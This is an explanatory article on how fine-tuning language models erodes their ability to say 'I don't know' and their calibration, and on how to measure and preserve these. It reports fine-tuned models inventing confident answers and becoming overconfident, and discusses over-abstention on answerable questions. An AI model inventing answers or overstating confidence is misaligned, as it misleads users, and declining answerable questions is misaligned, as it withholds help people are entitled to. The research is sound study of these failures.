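# Keeping abstention and calibrated uncertainty when fine-tuning language models

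## What fine-tuning can take away from an honest model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to teach a general model a specialist field, an output format or a body of new facts. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything the model learned before, so it can also change behaviour unrelated to the new examples. Two such behaviours are abstention, which means declining to answer because the model does not know, and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

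In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-weight chat model, a question about the news: whose death did Kevin Farrell announce on April 21, 2025? The correct answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ends before that date. The model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on 400 questions and answers about contracts between invented companies. Asked the same question, one copy answered "Ringo Starr's" and another answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." The researchers also asked for the delivery address in an invented contract that was not in the fine-tuning data. The original model asked for details, while a fine-tuned copy gave "953 Aupudl Street", an address in the style of those it had trained on.

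### How a model comes to say "I don't know"

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text.

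Base models tend to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a 70% probability on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers on all those questions would lower the training loss. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during a long pretraining run. They prove only part of this argument, but it fits their experiments on models of 0.5 to 70 billion weights. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

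Calibration alone does not produce abstention. A base model that spreads its probability thinly over ten cities will still name one when sampled. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, found no research on abstention in pretraining.

The habit of saying "I don't know" comes mostly from the next stages, called alignment or post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with the responses it should give, again by next-token prediction. In preference training, the developer collects judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better and trains the model to make the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate reward model that scores responses, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs. The model learns to admit ignorance if the examples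 or preferred responses do.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tracks abstention through these stages in Tülu 3, a model series whose developers released a copy after each one. On most kinds of unanswerable question, the share that the model correctly declined rose through SFT and DPO. But the share dropped sharply during SFT for questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't stated. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data held too few such prompts. Abstention also fell after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. So a developer's own post-training can remove abstention as well as add it. A user's later fine-tune is one more stage of the same kind, and its data often contains no abstentions.

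The later stage can change the weights in two common ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. A matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, and training changes only *B* and *A*. With a rank of 8, which Shen and colleagues used, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This makes training much less demanding, but the added product acts on every input, including questions unrelated to the new data. The Ringo Starr answer came from the LoRA copy and the answer about the boy from full fine-tuning.

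### Three losses that share the name "hallucination"

Factual forgetting is when a model, after fine-tuning, wrongly answers a question it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models the countries of invented places. After learning that "Bergadena", spliced from Bergamo and Pasadena, is in Greece, a model may give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. The similarity between the names seems to cause the forgetting. Training on a million new facts cut accuracy on facts the model already knew by 39 percentage points from its peak when the invented places had city-like names, but by at most 4 points when they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

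Loss of abstention means that a model stops declining questions it could never answer. In the Farrell case, the model had no facts about the announcement to forget, but after fine-tuning it stopped admitting that it didn't know.

The probabilities a model attaches to its answers can become less well calibrated even as the answers improve. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version on multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1%, but the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy also rose, from about 7 to about 17 percentage points. Part of the increase came from the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the assistant's, but across six models the tuning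 itself accounted for most of it. One cause they cite from earlier work is that reward models often favour confident responses, correct or not. The comparison covers only the developer's post-training, and a user's later fine-tuning could do more or less harm.

The literature often calls all of this hallucination, but different papers apply the word to different kinds of questions. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, while Shen and colleagues use the word for invented answers where the model never had the knowledge. A reader who sees that a method "reduces hallucinations" therefore has to check which questions the test contained.

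The distinction between forgetting facts and losing abstention matters because the two can have different causes. Kaplan and colleagues considered a behavioural explanation of forgetting: every SFT example comes with an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Their results with random identifiers count against this, since those examples also came with answers and did little harm. But they measured harm only on questions the model had known. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a habit of answering explains the loss of abstention, for which it is a more plausible cause. A method that prevents forgetting may thus do nothing to preserve abstention.

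Repairing calibration does not necessarily restore abstention either. Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all of a model's output scores by one fitted number, which changes the model's confidence but not the order of the candidate tokens. If a system always takes the most probable token, a model that answered "Ringo Starr's" before the repair will still give that answer, with a lower probability. A developer could add a rule that withholds any answer below a confidence threshold, which Wen and colleagues describe as the typical way to get from calibration to abstention. How well the rule works depends on the model's calibration on the questions users ask, and a model that is well calibrated on trivia can be badly calibrated on contracts.

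Restoring a model's ability to abstain can make it decline too often. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes over-abstention, saying "I don't know" to questions the model could have answered, as a known risk of training models to abstain. If a model knows where Milan is but declines to say, the user gets no correct answer, just as if the model had forgotten.

"Known" and "unknown" here always refer to a particular model at a particular time. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the model answered them correctly before fine-tuning. Other work samples several answers to each question, because one correct answer may be luck. Many abstention tests instead use questions that nobody could answer, such as whether humans will ever discover alien life. Unlike the Farrell question, these may reveal through their wording alone that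 no answer exists, so success on them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Abstention and harm refusal

Chat models also decline requests that are dangerous or forbidden. This behaviour, called harm refusal, is separate from abstaining for lack of knowledge, since a model may have learned how to make a poison and still decline to explain it. The terminology often blurs the distinction. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, whether because of the question, the model's knowledge or human values, so their term includes harm refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues treat refusals based on policy, safety or copyright separately. "Refusal-aware tuning", a common term in papers on methods, means teaching a model to say "I don't know", not to refuse dangerous requests. Some newer papers call it abstention fine-tuning.

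Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety overlap somewhat inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares a model's internal activations on prompts it declines with those on closely matched prompts it answers, and takes the average difference as a "refusal direction". The two kinds of refusal share a dominant direction, but the direction extracted from safety refusals carries over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which adds ambiguous questions to the comparison, also finds only partial overlap. Fine-tuning might therefore damage both behaviours or only one, so a safety test on dangerous requests cannot replace a test of abstention.

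### Recognising what one knows, and saying so

Work on honesty in language models divides it into two abilities, self-knowledge and self-expression. *BeHonest* (2024) describes self-knowledge as a model's awareness of the limits of its knowledge, and *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes self-expression as expressing that knowledge faithfully. In practice, "awareness" means that something in the model's internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it cannot, which need not imply anything about experience. A model that fabricates an answer may lack this difference, or may have it and answer anyway.

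Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that SFT mainly damages a model's ability to express that it doesn't know an answer. They trained simple classifiers to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the model on a set of factual questions then markedly reduced its honesty, but the same classifiers still worked well on the new activations. After fine-tuning on the invented contracts, however, Shen and colleagues plotted the model's final-layer activations and could no longer distinguish questions it had grounds to answer from questions it didn't.

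The two findings may be compatible. The plots show only a few directions in a space of thousands, so a classifier can find a difference that they miss. The fine-tuning data also differed. However, Shi and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, and a model can detect a false premise without any record of which facts it has learned. Their evidence makes it plausible that recognition survives an ordinary fine-tune, but does not establish this for questions like the one about Farrell. If recognition does survive, a repair only has to make the output depend on it again, which should take far less training than reteaching the boundary between known and unknown.

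### Where one can intervene

Someone fine-tuning a model can change the data, the labels, the training objective, which weights are trained, or the finished model. To change the data, they can leave out examples that do harm or mix in examples of the behaviour worth keeping, which researchers call replay. To change the labels, they can keep a question and replace its target answer, for instance with "I don't know" where the model did not know.

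Which of these options the trainer can use depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. If the aim is to teach a format or a tone, the trainer can drop or relabel any new facts in the data, because they are incidental. But a model being taught the contents of 20 contracts has to learn the facts it doesn't know, so the trainer can't drop or relabel them. The trainer can still add abstentions about other contracts.

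A trainer can add a penalty to the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises. The penalty can apply to drifting from the outputs of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the update, or to confidence that accuracy does not justify. The trainer can also restrict the weights by freezing some of them, so that the update can disturb less of the old behaviour. After training, they can rescale the model's probabilities or move selected weights back towards their earlier values.

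Several of these ideas come from older research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the practical obstacles to using them in language models: replay may need past data that only the developer has, penalties can add storage and computation, and changes to the architecture often require task-specific parts. The lack of past data is a serious problem for preserving abstention, because developers seldom publish the examples that taught it. When Shen and colleagues tested replay, they had to assemble a substitute for that data from real and invented questions that the original model had not encountered.

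The original model is often easier to keep than its training data. A trainer needs it to sort questions into known and unknown, to penalize drift from it during training, and to restore weights afterwards, so a fine-tuning job that overwrites the only copy rules out much of this.

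## Measuring abstention and calibration before and after fine-tuning

The tester first runs a saved copy of the original model to sort questions by whether that model can answer them, and builds test sets from the sorted questions. The tester then scores abstention and confidence for both the original and the fine-tuned model, using the same questions and prompts.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

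An awkward prompt can make a model miss a question it could otherwise answer. To account for this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked each question many times, a procedure they call SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

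For each question they wrote 10 prompts, each of which showed the model four similar questions with their answers before the real one. For each prompt they collected one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and 16 by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The question's category depends on how many of these 170 answers are correct.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example, with the correct answer | Share of questions |
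|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

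The model named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District under some prompts and gave the right answer under others. A tester who used only one prompt would have classified that fact as known or unknown depending on which prompt they happened to choose.

Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked the categories indirectly. If the Unknown label is right, a model fine-tuned on other questions should still fail the Unknown ones, and their fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of them correctly. Labels based on fewer than 10 prompts did worse on this check. So did labels based on P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when shown a proposed answer, although Gekhman and colleagues call that comparison preliminary.

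Sorting the whole dataset took more than 15 million model calls. Using fewer samples per question reduces the number of calls but labels too many questions as unknown. If a model has a 5% chance of producing the right answer each time, ten independent samples will all miss it about 60% of the time, while 160 samples almost never will. The tester later counts some correct answers to the mislabelled questions as failures to abstain.

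A chat model may decline a question it could have answered. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) identifies this as an obstacle to measuring honesty at all, because the tester does not know how many of the declined questions the model would have got right. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) address this by asking the declined questions again, with instructions that remove the option to abstain, and grading the forced answers. Sorting questions in the style of SLiCK requires the same instructions when testing a chat model.

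Fine-tuning can also make the labels out of date. If it erases a fact and the model then abstains on the question, this counts as over-abstention under the original labels, even though the model no longer has the answer. The tester should therefore keep the original labels to measure factual forgetting, and sort the test questions again with the fine-tuned model to judge whether its abstentions are appropriate.

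### Building the test sets

The first test set contains known questions that are not in the fine-tuning data, and it measures both factual forgetting and over-abstention. HighlyKnown questions suit it best because the model should clearly answer them. The right behaviour on WeaklyKnown questions is debatable, since the model's most probable answer is wrong but sampling sometimes produces the correct one, so their results belong in a separate row.

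Keeping test questions out of the training data requires removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, dropped 105 of 3,105 candidate training questions because they were too similar to a test question. The criteria included a shared run of 13 words or word parts, or an overlap of at least half the words.

Two further sets contain questions whose answers the model does not know, one near the topic of the fine-tuning and one far from it. For the model trained on invented contracts in the previous section, the near set would ask about other invented contracts, and the far set might ask about news from after the model's training data ends. Fine-tuning can do damage even on the far set. Gekhman and colleagues used seven types of question only for testing, so a model trained on where places are could be tested on who founded what. Training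 on unknown facts lowered accuracy on those seven types as well.

Existing datasets can supply questions for the far set. Wen and colleagues list PUQA, about scientific papers from 2023; ElectionQA23, about elections that year; and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things. But newer models' pretraining data may include the 2023 material, so the tester has to sort these questions too.

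The last set contains questions that nobody could answer. SelfAware and KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions) cover many kinds of unanswerable questions. FalseQA has 4,730 questions, and its unanswerable ones assume a nonexistent relation between things. RefuNQ replaces nouns in ordinary questions with invented concepts. Each collection also includes answerable questions for comparison, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) trims FalseQA and RefuNQ so that each has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

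Unanswerable questions and unknown ones test different things, because a model may be able to recognize an unanswerable question from its wording. The unknown question "Where is Benedict located?" has the same form as "Where is Paris located?", so a model can abstain on the first and answer the second only if its output depends on what it has learned. A model trained on examples like those in FalseQA may therefore score very well on that dataset and still make up delivery addresses it doesn't know. Unanswerable sets are convenient because their labels hold for every model, but they cannot replace sets of unknown questions.

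### Deciding which replies are abstentions

Before computing any rate, the tester has to decide which replies count as abstentions. The simplest way is to search for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure". *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) instead uses embeddings to compare each reply's meaning with a list of common abstention phrases, which can catch wordings missing from the list. A second language model can also grade each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

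Moon compared a phrase rule and a language-model grader with human judgement. He labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without seeing which model had written them, had an AI system label them separately, and settled the disagreements. The language-model grader, Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, matched the final labels on 97.1% of replies. The phrase rule, which looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence and for the correct answer anywhere in the reply, matched on 83.8%. Part of the difference comes from judging correctness, because the percentages cover all three grades.

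Abstentions alone were hard to detect, however. By the language-model grader's count, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without declaring it there. In three of the four model series Moon tested, nearly all abstentions were of the second kind, and the phrase rule found almost none of them.

Fine-tuning can change how a model words its replies. If the original model opens with "I don't know" and the fine-tuned one writes "The document does not specify this", a rule that searches only for the first phrase will show a drop in abstention that never happened. Some replies both abstain and answer, as in an example from Wen and colleagues where the model says it can't answer and then offers a guess. The tester needs a fixed rule for scoring these mixed replies, and a hand-labelled sample of replies from each model.

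### Scoring abstention

The usual summary is the F1 score, with unanswerable questions as the class to detect. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A useless model can have nearly the same F1 score for abstention as one that separates answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind, and the first model abstains on all of them. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The second model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones. Its precision is 60/70, or 0.86, and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 is 0.71.

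The two models differ in their refusal gap, which is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The gap is 0 for the model that always abstains and 50 percentage points for the other.

Shi and colleagues report both measures, and their results show this problem. After fine-tuning on factual questions, their Llama model had an F1 of 56.5% on FalseQA and a gap of 23 points. A version trained with some "I don't know" examples mixed in had an F1 of 67.1% but a gap of only 2 points. If the two halves of the test were equal in size, those figures imply that the second version abstained on about 99% of the unanswerable questions and 97% of the answerable ones, yet it would look like the better model on F1 alone.

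F1 also depends on the mix of questions. If a share *p* of the test is unanswerable, a model that always abstains scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.46 when *p* is 30% and 0.89 when it is 80%. An F1 score is hard to interpret without this baseline. The refusal gap does not depend on the mix, but it does not show the overall level of abstention. Abstention rates of 60% and 10% give the same gap as 95% and 45%, so a report should print both rates.

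Older results often give only one abstention rate. *R-Tuning* (2023), which introduced an early method for teaching abstention, reports that its models declined between 87% and 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets. A model that declined nearly every question, answerable or not, could produce the same rates, so the rate on answerable questions is also needed. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), the base version of Llama 2 declined about 7% of unanswerable questions and nearly the same share of answerable ones, so the 7% is not evidence that it recognised which questions were unanswerable.

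Different papers also use the name F1 for different quantities. In their survey, Wen and colleagues include wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator of recall, because they think the model should have abstained on those too. If the second model in the example above got 20 of its answerable questions wrong, its F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.63 under that definition. The F-score for SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, mostly measures knowledge. It combines the share of all questions that the model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly.

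All these scores change when a prompt makes the model more or less cautious overall. Pan and colleagues therefore propose the Refusal Index, which measures whether a model abstains more often on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. The two-pass test described above counts how many questions the model declined or answered, and how many of each it got wrong when it had to answer. Pan and colleagues use these counts to estimate a rank correlation between the probability of abstaining and the probability of error. A value of 1 means that both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means that abstention is unrelated to difficulty.

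In a test of five models on SimpleQA, using four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution, the standard deviation across prompts averaged 39% of the mean for the abstention rate, 22% for the SimpleQA F-score and 9% for the Refusal Index. The index is useful after fine-tuning because it varies least with the prompt. If the abstention rate falls but the index holds steady, the model has become less cautious overall, and changing the prompt may be enough to correct that. A fall in the index is worse, because the model now abstains on the wrong questions. One weakness of the index is that its second pass uses a different prompt, which can itself change the model's answers.

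The index also offers some evidence that unknown and unanswerable questions require different abilities. Pan and colleagues compared questions drawn from Wikipedia with a mixture in which half the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 0.36 on the Wikipedia questions and 0.12 on the mixture, while Mistral Large scored 0.50 and 0.52. The evidence is limited because it covers only five models and one kind of unanswerable question, but it gives no reason to use one set in place of the other.

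### Scoring confidence

A confidence score can be obtained in several ways, which often give different results. Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. It works well when the answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test, but in free text the probability is spread over the many ways to word the same answer. Agreement between samples is the share of repeated answers that have the same content. It handles different wordings, but it requires many model calls, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

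Stated confidence tends to be too high. In 9 of the 12 model versions that Moon tested, at least 84% of the stated confidence values were 90% or higher, although the models answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer. Pan and colleagues compared three methods of estimating confidence for Qwen3-32B, and only the one based on repeated sampling showed that the model was overconfident. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same method of estimating confidence both times.

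Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence lies from accuracy. The tester groups answers with similar confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* is the total, *a*ᵢ is the group's accuracy and *c*ᵢ is its average confidence. Take 100 answers. The model gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those are right, so accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 are right, so accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

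A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are not useful. The model in this example is right 64% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.64, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

For that purpose the tester needs a measure of ranking, such as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is 0.58 in the worked example, so high confidence is only a weak sign that an answer is right.

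The prediction rejection ratio measures the same ability by withholding answers. The tester removes answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and plots how many errors remain. Removing answers at random gives a baseline curve, and removing every wrong answer first gives the best possible curve. The ratio is the area between the baseline and the model's curve, divided by the area between the baseline and the best curve. In the example, those areas are 0.018 and 0.115, so the ratio is 0.16.

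When every answer is either right or wrong, this version of the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so there is no need to report both. The ratio is more useful for summaries or long answers that can earn partial credit. Another version plots the average quality of the answers that remain, and its values can't be compared with values from this one.

A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 50 correct answers a confidence of 0.95 and 50 wrong answers a confidence of 0.85. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the model is far too confident in the wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45.

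Training can produce a milder form of this. Moon followed four model series from supervised fine-tuning to preference training and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. After he rescaled each version's probabilities with a single fitted temperature, calibration error and AUROC differed little between the two stages. Preference training had inflated the confidence values but left their order largely intact. Rescaling can correct inflated values but can't restore a lost order, and a tester who reports only ECE can't tell which problem has occurred.

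Both measures require an answer to every question. If the fine-tuned model answers hard questions that the original declined, its ECE covers a harder set of questions, so the two values are not comparable. Forcing both models to answer the same questions avoids this.

### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

A tester could try to control abstention by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule with a threshold *t*: a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention *t*. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that followed this rule would abstain more as *t* rose.

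Moon tested whether open models do. His main experiment covered three training stages of each of four model series (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), for a total of 12 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. He used 1,000 short factual questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, and gave the models thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99. On 500 of the questions, he also tried adding a line to the prompt telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

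At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect with the line in place, where raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

The models may have rated nearly all their answers below 50%, which would make abstaining at every threshold consistent. Moon's data can't rule this out, but they suggest that abstaining so often was not a sensible policy. He used questions with known results to convert each model's P(True) score into a calibrated probability, and answered whenever it exceeded 0.5. He answered 46% of the same questions this way, with 71% accuracy, while the models had answered only 7% with the "I abstain" line.

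Moon also tested the models on a version of the task that didn't require self-assessment. He showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The test did not fully exclude self-assessment, since some models relied on their own P(True) about as much as on the probability in the prompt.

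Size made some difference. Among eight further models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 responded clearly to the threshold when the prompt stated the probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points. Moon did not test frontier models, but cites Kalai and colleagues, who found that four of them abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, those four still scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

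Fine-tuning models to follow abstention thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when he put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. Testing with only one of these prompts would have shown either near-total abstention or hardly any. The result comes from one training recipe, which worked better on a Qwen model, but it is reason enough to test every fine-tuned model with more than one wording.

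### What to report before and after an update

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that leaderboards should report correct, wrong and abstained replies separately, along with calibration measures. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing, so accuracy alone rewards guessing. Judging a fine-tune only by its accuracy on the new task has the same problem. The table lists a minimum set of figures to compute for both the original and the fine-tuned model.

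| Figure | Test questions | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with forced answers | Known, held out of training | Factual forgetting |
| Correct, wrong and abstained shares | Known, held out of training | Over-abstention |
| Correct, wrong and abstained shares | Unknown near the topic, unknown far from it, and unanswerable, each on its own | Loss of abstention, and how far it spreads |
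| Refusal gap between each of those three sets and the known questions | All four sets | Whether abstention still falls on the right questions |
| ECE and AUROC from one source of confidence, with forced answers | Known and unknown together | Inflated confidence (ECE) or a lost ranking (AUROC) |
| Abstention rates under a second prompt wording | All four sets | Abstention that depends on the prompt |
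| Agreement between the abstention grader and human labels | A sample of replies from each model | Errors in the measurement itself |

Small test sets make these figures noisy. With 100 questions in each set, the 50-point gap between refusal rates of 60% and 10% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. With 1,000 questions in each, the margin is less than 4 points.

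## Removing training facts the model does not know, or stopping early

Suppose a training set pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County", and the model has no record of Benedict. Training can lower the loss on this example in two ways. The model can memorise the fact, or it can learn to answer questions of this form with the name of a place, stated without hesitation. According to the behavioural account, the second lesson carries over to similar questions, so training a model on answers it could not have given teaches it to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Gekhman and colleagues trace this conjecture to several earlier sources, including a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The conjecture suggests keeping such facts out of the training data.

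### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

To test the conjecture, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 question-answer pairs about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of Unknown examples (those the model never answered correctly in 170 attempts) from none to all. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it could reproduce every training answer. No person, place or thing in the training set appeared in the test set, so the new facts could not help with the test questions. A lower test score therefore meant that the model was using its existing knowledge less well.

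The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. A simple regression describes the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* and *U* are the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it lowers accuracy by 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4 percentage points. On question types absent from training, the coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs.

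Gekhman and colleagues interpret this spread to unrelated questions as support for the behavioural account, but the support is indirect. These models answered every test question at every stage, so the experiment shows that they lost facts but can't show whether they became less likely to abstain.

### Stopping early and filtering

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a held-out development set peaks. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with filtering, which deletes the Unknown examples before training. At the early stopping point, the full and filtered datasets gave almost the same accuracy, so the Unknown examples had had little effect by then. After 50 epochs the filtered datasets gave clearly better accuracy, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples removed. Kaplan and colleagues found the same on newer models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points when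 the training data included unknown facts and held steady when it did not.

Early stopping takes less work than removing unknown facts because the training data doesn't have to be sorted, but it depends on the development set. In this experiment the development questions resembled the test questions, so the development score fell as soon as the model began to lose old facts. If the development set only measures performance on a new task, such as filling in a form correctly, the score may not fall when this happens. The development set should therefore include questions from outside the training data that the model could already answer before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues add that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because the best stopping point can differ between tasks.

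Early stopping may also do little to preserve abstention. A model learns the answer format in the first epochs, and if it learns to always answer at the same time, stopping when accuracy peaks will be too late to prevent it. None of these experiments tested this directly.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the facts a model knows best make the safest training data. They trained on one category at a time, always with 6,142 examples.

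| Training examples | Test accuracy at early stop | Test accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model gets right under some prompts and wrong under others, gave the best overall result. Most of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy at the early stop was 69.9%, against 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Training on facts the model only sometimes retrieves seems to help it retrieve others. A model trained for 50 epochs on Unknown facts correctly answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions, though the original model had answered them all correctly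 under every prompt.

### Relabelling unknown questions

A trainer can also keep the Unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set that was half Known and half Unknown. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the new answers, it was 61.8% at both points, which looks like a large improvement with no decay.

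But the 61.8% covers only the questions that the relabelled model answered, which were 58.7% of the test at the early stop and 55.6% after 50 epochs. The ordinary model answered all of them. Multiplying each model's accuracy by the share of questions it answered makes the two comparable.

| Labels for Unknown examples | Stopping point | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
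| Original answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabelled model gives fewer correct answers than the ordinary one, so its gain comes entirely from giving fewer wrong answers. With early stopping, it avoids about five wrong answers for each correct one it loses. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one 0, the relabelled model scores higher when an abstention is worth more than about 0.16.

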